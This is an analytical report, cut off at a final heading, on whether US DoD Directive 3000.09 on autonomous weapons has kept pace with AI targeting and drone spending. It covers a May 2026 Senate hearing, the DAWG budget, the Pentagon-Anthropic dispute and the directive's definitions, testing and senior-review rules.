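# Senators' argument that DoD Directive 3000.09 has not kept pace with AI-targeted autonomous munitions

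## The hearing, the drone budget and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems", is the US Defense Department's internal policy on weapons that can find and attack targets with little or no further input from a person. The department issued it in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. On 19 May 2026 Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said at a hearing that the department was combining AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions at a pace the directive "was not designed to contemplate". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed that the directive needs updating. The remaining questions are what the update should do and whether Congress should write the rules itself.

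Ernst chairs the Subcommittee on Emerging Threats and Capabilities, a panel of the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Elissa Slotkin of Michigan is its senior Democrat. Michael was the chief witness, alongside one official each from the Army, Navy and Air Force. The hearing was officially about science and technology spending for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The official transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities* (2026), shows that senators spent most of an hour and a half on laboratories, small-business grants, chip sales to China and the Pentagon's quarrel with the AI company Anthropic. Ernst raised the directive in a single exchange with Michael, and no other senator mentioned it by name. She made the fairly mild claim that policy is where "we probably lag behind".

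### Directives, statutes and the yearly defense bill

The Defense Department's leaders issue directives on their own authority and can amend or cancel them without a vote in Congress. Directives bind the armed services and the civilian offices under those leaders. Michael agreed with Ernst but told her that the Pentagon's policy office takes the lead on amending 3000.09, so he would not lead the revision himself. The president can also order a change, as President Trump did seventeen days after the hearing in a memorandum of 5 June 2026 known as NSPM-11, which gave the department 90 days to update the directive.

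A statute needs a majority in both the House and the Senate and then the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so it is slow to pass and equally slow to repeal. A new defense secretary can replace the directive but has to obey a statute until Congress changes it. Congress can also pass a law requiring the department to revise a directive, or copy parts of a directive into law so that no later secretary can drop them.

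When Congress wants to do any of this, it usually uses the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA. The armed services committees of the House and Senate each draft a version, each chamber votes on its own, negotiators merge the two, and the result goes to the president. Most bills fail somewhere in a process like this, but the NDAA rarely does. Fiscal 2025 was the 64th year in a row for which Congress enacted it, according to the *Defense Primer* (2025) from the Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff. Because the bill is so likely to pass, members add policy on many subjects to it, and the fiscal 2025 act ran to 794 pages.

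The NDAA sets policy and authorizes programs up to stated sums, but Congress must provide the funds in separate legislation. A rule on autonomous weapons and the money to buy them can therefore be in different bills that advance at different speeds.

The House draft of the fiscal 2027 bill would require the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons, and the Senate draft has more detailed provisions on them, the Arms Control Association reported in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The House passed its bill on 22 July 2026. Congress had not agreed on a final text by 17 November, when Legal 500 published *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, and the Democrats' victory in both chambers that month had made the bill's prospects harder to predict.

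Under an executive order of September 2025, the Defense Department also calls itself the Department of War, which the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026) describes as a secondary designation. Witnesses at the hearing used both names for the department, sometimes within one answer.

### One target, from sensor to strike

An autonomous munition is a drone or missile, usually expendable, with software that can find a target or home in on it. The simplest kind, the heat-seeking missile, has steered itself towards aircraft engines since the 1950s. A cheap drone can now carry a camera and an image-recognition model, which let it look for a particular type of vehicle rather than just a source of heat.

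AI-driven targeting uses AI software to detect, identify, rank or recommend targets. The software may run on the munition or on computers in a command post hundreds of miles away.

Suppose an enemy crew has parked a mobile rocket launcher under some trees. The chain from sensor to strike might go like this:

1. A surveillance drone passes overhead and sends video to a command post. Recognition software, trained on a large number of labelled pictures of military vehicles, draws a box around a shape in the video, labels it "rocket launcher" and attaches a confidence score.
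2. Other software compares this detection with whatever else is known about the spot, perhaps a radio signal from the same trees and a satellite picture from that morning, and combines them into one entry with map coordinates.
3. The system places the launcher on a ranked list with other possible targets and proposes a weapon that is close enough to hit it.
4. An officer looks at the entry, checks for civilians nearby and for anything in the rules of engagement that would forbid an attack, and approves it.
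5. A crew launches an attack drone loaded with the coordinates and a picture of the launcher. Near the end of the flight, enemy jamming cuts the radio link. The drone's own software matches the view from its camera to the picture and steers it into the launcher.

In this version a person selected the launcher, so the drone would count as a semi-autonomous weapon, which the directive defines as one meant to engage only targets or target groups that an operator has selected. If the crew instead had no coordinates and sent the same drone to search a wide stretch of forest and attack whatever its software classified as a rocket launcher, the software would select the target. The drone would then most likely count as an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator once activated. The airframe, the camera and even the recognition model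 could be identical in both cases, so nobody can tell from a parts list or a photograph which of the directive's categories a munition belongs to.

The officer in step 4 matters just as much. If the software adds three entries a day to the list, the officer can study each one. If it adds three hundred, the officer still approves every strike, but the software has done most of the choosing, even though the munition's category hasn't changed.

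The Pentagon already has command-post software of roughly this kind. The best known is Palantir's Maven Smart System, which brings feeds from many sensors onto one screen and flags possible targets. In its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), the Department of War asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system, the Joint Fires Network.

The United States does not ban weapons that choose their own targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). DoD Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and extra approval by senior officials for certain autonomous weapons. In the Congressional Research Service's (2026) reading, a person can meet the judgment standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates on its own.

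### DAWG and its budget

The money that prompted Ernst's question is for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG). It took over from Replicator, a Biden-era effort to acquire thousands of cheap, expendable drones, mainly for the Pacific. Major General Steven Marks, DAWG's director, described its work to senators in March 2026. In *On the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), Marks wrote that the group has operators and engineers test systems together, and tries to match what commanders need with what industry can build. It also works on "orchestration tools", software that lets many drones from different makers operate together.

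DAWG received $225.9 million in fiscal 2026. For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much, according to Breaking Defense in *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). Bloomberg Government wrote in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) that this appeared to be the largest one-year increase for any defense program or office.

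The multiple is accurate, but in fiscal 2026 DAWG was a small office that tried out drones. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the new figure covers buying drones, training people to use them and keeping them running. At least some of that spending would therefore previously have appeared elsewhere in the budget. Most of the request, $53.6 billion, also appears in the department's budget book under the heading "Drone Dominance". That includes $39.2 billion for autonomous systems and the factories to make them, which the department calls a multi-year investment, and $14.4 billion for defending against drones.

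So more than a quarter of the total is for stopping other people's drones, and the rest would not all be spent in one year. Even if the $39.2 billion were spread equally over five years, it would still come to nearly $8 billion a year, about 35 times what DAWG had in 2026.

The $54.6 billion is also only a request. Only $1 billion of it is in the ordinary defense appropriation. The Pentagon put the other $53.6 billion into a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that cannot be filibustered and so needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Congress had enacted neither part by mid-November 2026. Jules Hurst, then the Pentagon's acting budget chief, said the department used reconciliation for one-time increases and fast-changing technology because it allows more freedom over when to spend.

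Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It will be led by a four-star officer and has a target start date of October 2027, as Vincent reported in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026).

### Ukraine, Iran and Anthropic

The 2012 policy came up in the spring of 2026 partly because of Ukraine, where Ernst said the time from invention to battlefield use had shrunk "from months to minutes". In March, Marks had given the Armed Services Committee the more specific example of Rubicon, a Russian unit with its own funding, purchasing and training that uses drones to hunt artillery and supply hubs behind the Ukrainian lines. Marks drew mostly an organizational lesson from it, that Russia gained its advantage by building a command around the drones. Both sides in Ukraine also jam radio links heavily, which makes a drone that can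 finish its attack without a link much more useful than one that can't.

US strikes on Iran began on 28 February 2026, less than three months before the hearing, and Iran sent drones against American forces in the Persian Gulf. Ernst said the campaign was the first combat use of LUCAS, a cheap American attack drone that flies into its target. Michael said that trying LUCAS in the war zone had helped the department develop it faster and turn it into a regular acquisition program. The war also made Michael want autonomous systems that can find and destroy sea mines.

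Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, said that American forces had also used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in combat operations against Iran since the first strikes, and that the Pentagon's chief information officer had confirmed in March that they were still using it. Michael did not dispute this. But Kelly did not say what Claude had been used for, and Ernst did not say that LUCAS had picked any of its own targets. The testimony establishes that cheap attack drones and AI models were both used in the same war, but not that anyone had connected them.

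The Pentagon was by then using Claude while in a dispute with its developer, Anthropic. The company had refused to let the department use its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the department insisted on the right to use them for any lawful purpose. On 27 February, the day before the strikes, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth then had the department designate the company a supply-chain risk, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A federal judge ruled in August that the blacklisting was illegal. The department said in September that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

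At the hearing, Michael described a wider disagreement, saying the existing contract barred the department from using Claude for battlefield management, weapons development, directing missile interceptions or targeting an enemy's military infrastructure. Senator Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, objected that these limits had never been public. Michael promised to try to get Peters a copy of the contract if the lawyers allowed it.

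Whichever account of the contract is right, Anthropic had ruled out something that Directive 3000.09 allows. For a few months, the strictest limit on how the Pentagon could use one of its main AI models in weapons came from a supplier's terms of service. Slotkin thought the department had been foolish to start the dispute, but she told Michael that private companies should not decide the rules and that it was Congress's job to set "left and right limits".

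## What Directive 3000.09 requires

Slotkin wanted Congress to set limits on these weapons, but the Pentagon had already set some for itself. The version of Directive 3000.09 in force at the hearing was the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved on 25 January of that year. It sorts weapons by who selects the target, sets design and testing requirements for all the weapons it covers, and requires two rounds of approval by senior officials for some autonomous weapons, but it doesn't ban any weapon.

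### A ban that never existed

Many people have thought the directive requires a "human in the loop", including officers whose work it governs. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, a division chief in the Pentagon's counter-drone office, said that under existing policy "you have to have a human within the decision cycle at some point". Two months later General Mike Murray, who led Army Futures Command, described a similar requirement for lethal attacks on people. In *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS, Gregory Allen quoted both officers and pointed out that neither this directive nor any other Pentagon policy contained such a requirement. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the 2012 or 2023 version of the directive.

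Defending a base against drones is among the uses that the directive specifically exempts from senior review. Pelini's belief that policy forbade it was an odd mistake for an officer whose job was to develop counter-drone weapons.

Kahn (2023) explains in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* that the original directive restricted neither the development nor the use of autonomous weapons, and that it had a ten-year lifespan because officials must update, cancel or renew every Defense Department directive within a decade. Human Rights Watch had mistakenly called it "the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons". Some leaders inside the department also mistook the review process for a bureaucratic barrier to such weapons. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular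 weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. That may well describe current practice, but Directive 3000.09 does not require it.

### Autonomous, supervised and semi-autonomous weapons

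Allen gives the Harpy, a decades-old Israeli drone, as an example of an autonomous weapon system, meaning one that "can select and engage targets" by itself once activated. In its autonomous mode, the Harpy circles over a region for up to nine hours, waiting for radar emissions that match a library stored on board. When it detects a match, usually from an air defense radar, it homes in on the source and attacks without a person having selected that particular radar. The Harpy also shows that a weapon can be autonomous under the directive without using machine learning, which the definition never mentions.

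An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system gives operators "the ability to intervene and terminate engagements" before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. The Navy's Aegis combat system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, can work this way. Scharre (2023) uses Aegis as an example in *NOTEWORTHY*, a line-by-line commentary on the directive, and adds that Aegis and the Army's Patriot missile batteries both have modes with different amounts of autonomy. Scharre led the Pentagon group that drafted the directive's 2012 version.

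Under the directive, a weapon that chooses and fires at targets by itself is autonomous even if a person supervises it. An Aegis crew that watches the system choose and shoot at incoming missiles, ready to stop it, is therefore operating an autonomous weapon. Many people use the term more narrowly. The Congressional Research Service, for instance, writes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons, which makes sense only if supervised defensive systems like Aegis don't count.

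The software in a semi-autonomous weapon system may find, track and identify possible targets, alert the operator to them, time the shot and guide the weapon on its final approach, as long as the operator decides what to attack. With the Javelin anti-tank missile, for example, a soldier locks the infrared seeker onto a particular tank, fires, and can take cover while the missile steers itself to the target.

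The operator of a semi-autonomous weapon may also select "specific target groups" rather than single targets. That phrase caused a lot of confusion after 2012, so the 2023 version defines it. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank doesn't. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the document, because it settles how much a weapon can choose its own targets before it becomes autonomous. If a surveillance aircraft has just found three rocket launchers at a farm and an operator sends a drone after them, the operator is using a semi-autonomous weapon.

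The definitions still overlap. A weapon is autonomous if it can select its own targets, but semi-autonomous if it is intended to attack only targets an operator has selected, and some weapons meet both tests. For example, a missile that switches on its seeker after launch and attacks whatever it detects counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view at that moment. The crew's procedures can therefore determine how a missile is classified, even if it is capable of attacking something else. This overlap probably contributes to the lack of agreement about what "autonomous weapons" means, which *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) treats as a critical gap.

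The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or autonomous systems that aren't weapon systems. It refers readers to the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms for the meaning of "weapon system," so whether the directive covers targeting software in a command post depends partly on that definition.

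### What "appropriate" leaves open

The directive's central standard requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to enable commanders and operators to "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 revision kept this phrase. Scharre thinks changing it would have been very significant because American diplomats had made it a centerpiece of their position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations.

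The directive does not specify what level of human judgment is appropriate. An August 2018 US government paper, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" and explains that the right level can differ across weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. This flexibility is sensible because a Patriot crew may have seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles, while officers planning a strike on a warehouse may have days. A rule strict enough for the officers could leave the Patriot crew too little time to defend itself.

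The directive sets no minimum time for studying a target and no maximum number of targets per decision. It doesn't list what a person must know before approving an attack, or require anyone to approve each attack separately. Because the standard is flexible and the department decides for itself whether it has met it, an outsider would struggle to name a borderline case that clearly violated it.

The standard is also a rule about design. A weapon has to make human judgment possible, but that does not guarantee that an officer will exercise it. The directive separately requires people who authorize, direct or operate these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to obey the law of war, treaties, safety rules and their rules of engagement. Where a weapon uses AI, the department's 2020 AI Ethical Principles also apply, and they require personnel to use "appropriate levels of judgment and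 care". This adds an obligation to exercise judgment, but qualifies it with the same vague word, "appropriate".

### Design and testing duties

The directive's engineering requirements are more concrete, and apply even to semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that need no senior review. The armed services must verify and validate hardware and software, which means checking that a system meets its specifications and is fit for its purpose. They must also test the system under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. For a drone that recognizes vehicles, this ought to include testing with camouflage, decoys and jamming as well as clear pictures of parked trucks.

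The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attack within a period and area that match what its commander and operator intended, and within any other relevant constraints. If it can't, it must break off or get more input from an operator before continuing. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography", and this is the closest the directive comes to a prohibition. The directive gives no figures, and an acceptable period might range from nine hours for a radar-hunting drone over open sea to well under nine minutes over a city.

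A person's power to stop an attack depends on the type of weapon. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to end an engagement. For other weapons, the directive requires clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions, and the AI principles require an ability to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior. Neither provision guarantees that an operator can call back a drone after jamming has cut its radio link. In that situation, stopping the attack depends on the weapon's own limits on time and area.

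The weapon must also be robust enough to minimize failures and their consequences. Under the directive, causes of failure include coding errors, operator confusion and enemy decoys. The chief worry is an unintended engagement, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to attack, including excessive collateral damage. The directive uses "minimize" to mean that the services must reduce the risk to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission, since never firing the weapon would prevent all unintended engagements. It leaves others to determine the acceptable level and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds for risk and reliability.

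Controls and displays must make sense to a trained operator and show the system's status, which actions the operator performs, and which the system performs. Relevant personnel must be able to audit and explain the underlying technology and data. The services must certify that operators have been trained in what the weapon can do and where it fails. Lawyers must review every intended purchase or modification for consistency with domestic and international law, particularly the law of war.

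### Retesting after a software update

Because software changes constantly, the directive requires "appropriate" checks on any change after a weapon's initial operational testing, to make sure that it hasn't weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service reads the rule as covering changes that result from machine learning as well as those that programmers make by hand.

The directive tracks such changes through a weapon's operating states. A simple attack drone might have four: fly to the area, search, wait for approval, and attack. Engineers describe the permitted moves between states in what the directive calls a state transition matrix. If an update improves the drone's image recognition but doesn't change its states, a limited retest of the safety features might be enough. An update that lets the drone go from searching to attacking without approval changes the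 matrix, and the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation may order a new operational test of the whole system. That update would also make a semi-autonomous drone autonomous, and would probably require senior review.

For weapons that use AI, testers must confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms with new data. The services must also monitor weapons after fielding them, because a model that performed well in a desert can perform badly in a snowy forest even if its code has not changed. They must identify when a change in the design or the surroundings requires more tests.

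These duties apply however the department buys the weapon. But the testing director approves test plans only for major programs and others under that office's oversight. So for a cheap drone outside that group, the service that wants the weapon also plans much of the testing.

### Which weapons need senior review

Senior review comes on top of all this. The Department of Defense exempts four groups of weapons from it:

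- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which anyone intends them to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases with people in them, or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, and that select only "materiel" targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again selecting only materiel targets;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

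"Materiel" is the military's word for equipment. Scharre's examples include aircraft and vehicles as well as rockets and missiles, so the exemptions can cover weapons that target vehicles or aircraft and kill the people inside them, but not weapons that select people themselves as targets.

Every other autonomous weapon needs the review. That includes supervised weapons that select people and lethal autonomous weapons that search for targets offensively, like the drone searching the forest for rocket launchers. An older weapon also needs the review if engineers add an autonomous mode, unless its intended use is exempt. The exemptions depend on use as well as design, so a commander can't use a system fielded for base defense to hunt for targets without specific approval.

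Under the directive, the Pentagon's purchasing guidance must require programs to document why a weapon is exempt from senior review, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box that officials have to check. The directive doesn't specify who decides that a weapon is exempt, and no outside official has to confirm the decision. A working group of Pentagon officials can advise on whether a weapon needs review, but only when a service or agency requests it. Human Rights Watch (2023) fairly criticized the lack of clarity about who decides when a review is necessary.

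A weapon that has already passed senior review may need another if changes to its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures make it so different from the approved version that the earlier approval no longer covers it. In a 2022 CSIS publication, before the directive was revised, Allen warned that developers need to retrain machine learning models often, and that a full senior review after every retraining could become an insurmountable barrier. Allen proposed that officials approve the process for producing and testing updates, and specify in advance which new features would require another review.

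The 2023 text allows that scheme without explicitly adopting it. Routine retraining needs no new review if it stays within the scope of the original approval, so whether it needs one depends largely on how broadly officials wrote that approval. They could approve a drone's recognition software for one kind of vehicle in one region, or for all military vehicles anywhere. The directive sets no numerical threshold for a substantial difference.

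### Two rounds of signatures

The service or agency developing the weapon sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy. Three officials must approve the request before formal development begins. For a major program, this point is Milestone B, when a design leaves the stage of maturing technology and reducing risk. Three officials must also give approval before fielding. Two are the same as in the first round, but another official replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael holds.

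| What the officials check | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for research and engineering; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretary for policy; under secretary for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible in the planned use of the weapon | Demonstrations with the actual controls, doctrine and training show that it is possible |
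| Time and area | The design keeps attacks within the limits that commanders and operators intend | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The target-selection logic and the plan for use account for it | No separate item |
| Failure and tampering | The design addresses both | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for changes in surroundings, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests have assessed performance and shown that engineers can correct unintended behavior quickly |
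| Operators | No separate item | Controls are clear; training and doctrine are adequate |
| AI principles | Plans exist for following them | Deployment and use will follow them |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A legal review is complete |

The officials mostly review designs and plans before development and evidence before fielding. However, limits on time and area and the risk to non-targets are separate items only in the first review. Testing and legal review should catch some of the same problems later, but the three officials who approve fielding don't have to certify again that the finished weapon stays within its intended area.

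The directive's definition of fielding covers making a weapon available for operational use under any purchasing method, including prototype projects, so a program can't avoid the process by buying a weapon as a prototype. The definition excludes tests, exercises and experiments, so engineers can try out an autonomous drone on a range without the fielding signatures. Firing the same prototype at a real enemy looks very much like operational use, whatever the program calls it.

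The deputy secretary of defense may also waive the review in a case of "urgent military need", and any of the three under secretaries involved or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs may request a waiver. Scharre calls the provision an escape clause from the approval process. The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. The general duties on testing, training and legal review, which are in other parts of the document, still apply under a waiver.

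### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Ashton Carter, then the deputy secretary, signed the original directive on 21 November 2012, and a 2017 amendment only updated titles and references. Its ten-year limit had run out by the end of 2022. The department's own news article, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), attributes the revision to advances in technology and changes in the security environment and the Pentagon's structure. The review process in the 2012 directive required a signature from the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, a post that no longer existed.

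Horowitz described the revised directive as "not a major policy change". Breaking Defense reported that it grew from 15 pages to 24, largely through clarifications, ethical principles, a flowchart for determining whether a weapon needs review, and the new working group. But some of the changes expand what the Pentagon can do, while others restrict it.

Several changes made the rules stricter. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) limited how long an attack could take but not the area it could cover. The 2023 version limits both. It also adds an explicit check on risks to non-targets, monitoring after fielding, and repeat reviews for substantially modified weapons. Unlike the original, it addresses AI directly. This is relevant to Ernst's complaint because the directive in force in 2026 already had rules for AI in weapons, though it predates the Pentagon's plans to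 buy drones on anything like DAWG's scale.

Other changes relaxed the requirements. The 2012 directive required tests to "ensure" that a weapon behaved as intended, while the revision requires them to provide "sufficient confidence". The original exempted supervised weapons from senior review only if they defended the crewed platforms or installations where they were located. The revision extends the exemption to networked defenses some distance away and to the defense of uncrewed vehicles. Scharre noticed that the exemption for uncrewed vehicles omits the condition about sudden or massed attacks, which makes it wider than the exemption for defending people. The waiver is also easier to request, because one of the three reviewing officials can now ask for it alone, whereas in 2012 all three had to ask together.

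The 2012 waiver paragraph also expressly barred waivers of legal review. The 2023 paragraph omits that protection, which makes the guarantee of legal review less explicit, although the services still have a general duty to conduct legal reviews elsewhere in the text.

The 2023 version dropped a sentence about lost communications that could matter more for drones. The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that they could not choose new targets if they lost contact with their operators. Under both versions, a drone that loses its link may continue towards a launcher that an operator has already selected. If a drone is meant to start picking its own targets when the link fails, the 2023 version treats this as an autonomous mode, which normally requires senior review. The practical difference may therefore be small, but engineers now have to infer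 from the definitions what the old rule stated plainly about jamming.

The current directive requires senior review only for autonomous weapons, including those that can switch between autonomous and semi-autonomous modes. This scope is clearer than in the 2012 text, which referred to autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons that fell outside its exemptions. The Congressional Research Service still describes the review as covering some semi-autonomous systems.

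### What Congress had added by May 2026

Congress had not changed the directive's substance, but three defense acts gave its committees more information about it. The fiscal 2024 act requires the defense secretary to brief the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any modification, describing the change and the reasons for it, according to *FY2024 NDAA, Section 251* (2023) in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies. The update that NSPM-11 ordered would require such a briefing. The memorandum also requires yearly reviews, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), and any resulting changes to the directive would also need a briefing.

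The fiscal 2025 act added a yearly report on lethal autonomous weapons. While the bill was before Congress, DefenseScoop's *Congress to require rundown from DOD on approvals and deployments* (2024) noted that Pentagon officials had said little publicly about which weapons had gone through review. Under the provision in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1066*, the secretary must list the weapons that senior officials have approved, those that have received waivers, those under review and those that failed to win approval. The first report was due by 31 December 2025, and the requirement ends on 31 December 2029. Each report must be unclassified but may include a classified annex, and the law doesn't require the unclassified part to be published.

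The original four lists could also omit any autonomous weapon that qualifies for an exemption, because such a weapon needs neither senior approval nor a waiver of it. The section doesn't define "lethal autonomous weapon system," and the directive never uses the term, so the department has some freedom over what to include.

Congress narrowed the gap in the fiscal 2026 act. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1061* shows that lawmakers added legal reviews to three of the four lists in the yearly report. Read literally, this change makes the report cover an exempt weapon that is under legal review or has failed it, but not one that has passed. The same section requires the secretary to notify the committees within 30 days of issuing any waiver, giving the reason, a description of the weapon and how long the waiver should last. Unlike the yearly report, this requirement has no end date.

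All of these provisions apply after the department has acted, and none lets the committees block a weapon, refuse a waiver or keep a paragraph of the directive in place. Under the law in force when Ernst questioned Michael, the Pentagon could have removed senior review from the directive as long as the secretary briefed the committees within 30 days.

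## Senator Ernst's argument that the directive has been outpaced

Ernst said in her opening statement that she wanted to understand how the Pentagon was working with the leading AI labs and how it was using autonomous systems. She spent her first five minutes of questions on biomanufacturing and run-down laboratories, and asked about autonomous systems only in the second round. Her exchange with Michael about Directive 3000.09 was one long question, one answer and one reply, and takes up about two pages of the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript.

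### The exchange

Ernst said the department was making "major strides" in AI and autonomous warfare and that the whole committee supported the direction. But the "policy architecture" had to grow with the programs, she said, crediting Slotkin with the point, and this was where "we probably lag behind". Her reasons were that DAWG's budget was going from $225 million to $55 billion and that the department was joining AI-driven targeting to autonomous munitions "at a pace that DoD Directive 3000.09 was not designed to contemplate".

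(The transcript actually prints "AI-driven target". Military Times and The Cipher Brief both have "targeting", which makes more sense. The transcript has other slips too. Its cover calls the panel the Subcommittee on "Energy Threats", where the Senate Armed Services Committee's hearing page has "Emerging Threats".)

Ernst then asked Michael whether the department had "formally reviewed" whether its governance framework was keeping pace with DAWG's growth, and how to fix the problem if it wasn't.

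Michael answered only the second part. He said that "we have to evolve that", that the policy office would lead the work, and that the directive "absolutely needs updating" because of new capabilities, new threats and the lessons of the Iran war. He didn't say that anyone had carried out, started or planned a formal review, and Ernst didn't ask again.

She told him that she "absolutely" agreed. She said Congress understood the urgency and wanted to provide proper oversight, but "we do not want it to be taken as opposition to obtaining our goals". She added that China and Russia had fewer governance issues with autonomous systems and AI, but that the United States still wanted to align its own with its values.

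Michael's missing answer probably means that there was no completed review or that he didn't know of one. He runs research and engineering, while the Department of Defense's directive makes the under secretary for policy responsible for overseeing autonomous weapons, issuing guidance on carrying out the directive, and reviewing that guidance "as necessary" as technology advances. Nobody from the policy office testified, so a review could have existed there without Michael having the details. But he is one of the three officials who must approve certain autonomous weapons before formal development, and a completed review would have been an obvious thing to mention.

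### Money, drones and speed

Ernst argued that spending on autonomous weapons and the rate at which the military fields them are growing very fast, and that AI is taking over more of targeting. In her view, the directive was not written with either development in mind, so she concluded that governance has to change.

Almost everything else the witnesses discussed supports the first premise. Michael described a return to "large numbers of less-exquisite weapon systems" and said the department had signed deals with five new companies in the previous week to develop cheap cruise and hypersonic missiles. Chris Manning, the Army's witness, described a new Army program meant to turn soldiers' requests into working prototypes within months. The first of its three guiding principles is that "speed is more important than perfection", which is in some tension with the directive's requirement for "rigorous"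 testing.

The plans kept growing after the hearing, and in September Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command. He said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. His statement is very close to Ernst's complaint, though he was justifying a new command and she was asking about rules.

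Part of the testimony complicates this, because it indicates that the growth Ernst described is mostly in buying and using autonomous systems, and much less in the services' own research on them. When Senator Jack Reed asked the armed services where their research budgets were going up and down, the Army and Air Force witnesses both listed autonomy among the areas where they had taken "risk", meaning they had accepted less spending than they might want. The Army planned to rely on commercial investment instead. Ernst said later in the hearing that DAWG relies heavily on "nontraditional commercial vendors" for both hardware and software. If anything, this reliance helps her case, since a company new to defense work may change its software often and have little experience of military testing.

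The weakness in Ernst's argument is that she measured growth in dollars, which doesn't show how much more senior review the directive would require. She didn't say how many weapons the $55 billion would buy, how many designs there would be, or how many of them would count as autonomous under the directive. Senior officials approve a type of weapon, not each copy, so an order for 50,000 copies of an approved drone needs no more signatures than an order for 50. Fifty new designs with frequent software updates, however, could mean much more work. Semi-autonomous drones need no senior review.

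### AI on both sides of the decision

For the second premise, Ernst said only that the department was "integrating" AI-driven targeting with autonomous munitions. She did not name any targeting software or munition.

The word "integrating" matters in the example of the rocket launcher under the trees, where software works before and after the officer's approval, first in the command post and then on the drone. If the officer has hundreds of entries to get through and gives this one two seconds, any problem comes from using the two systems together with a hurried person in between. A reviewer who looked only at the drone would find nothing wrong with it, and one who looked only at the command-post software might not consider it a weapon.

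This is the best version of the premise, and Ernst may well have meant something like it, but she never mentioned the officer, the time available for a decision or the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The testimony is clearer about what the department wanted to do with AI than about what it was doing. Michael told Kelly that battlefield management, directing interceptions and developing weapons were uses "that we would like to advance into". He also suggested that Google might offer better capability for autonomous weapons because it has so much video from YouTube and home security cameras. But in the same exchange he called the sophistication of the department's use "very nascent" and said it was still in "very early days".

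Michael was defending the decision to drop Anthropic, so he had some reason to play down how much the military depended on its model. If his description is accurate, the department was just starting to integrate AI, while Ernst had spoken as if the integration was well under way. Both could be true, because the department had image-recognition software for targeting long before it had chatbots on classified networks. The hearing produced no figures that would settle the question.

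### What the directive's authors had in mind

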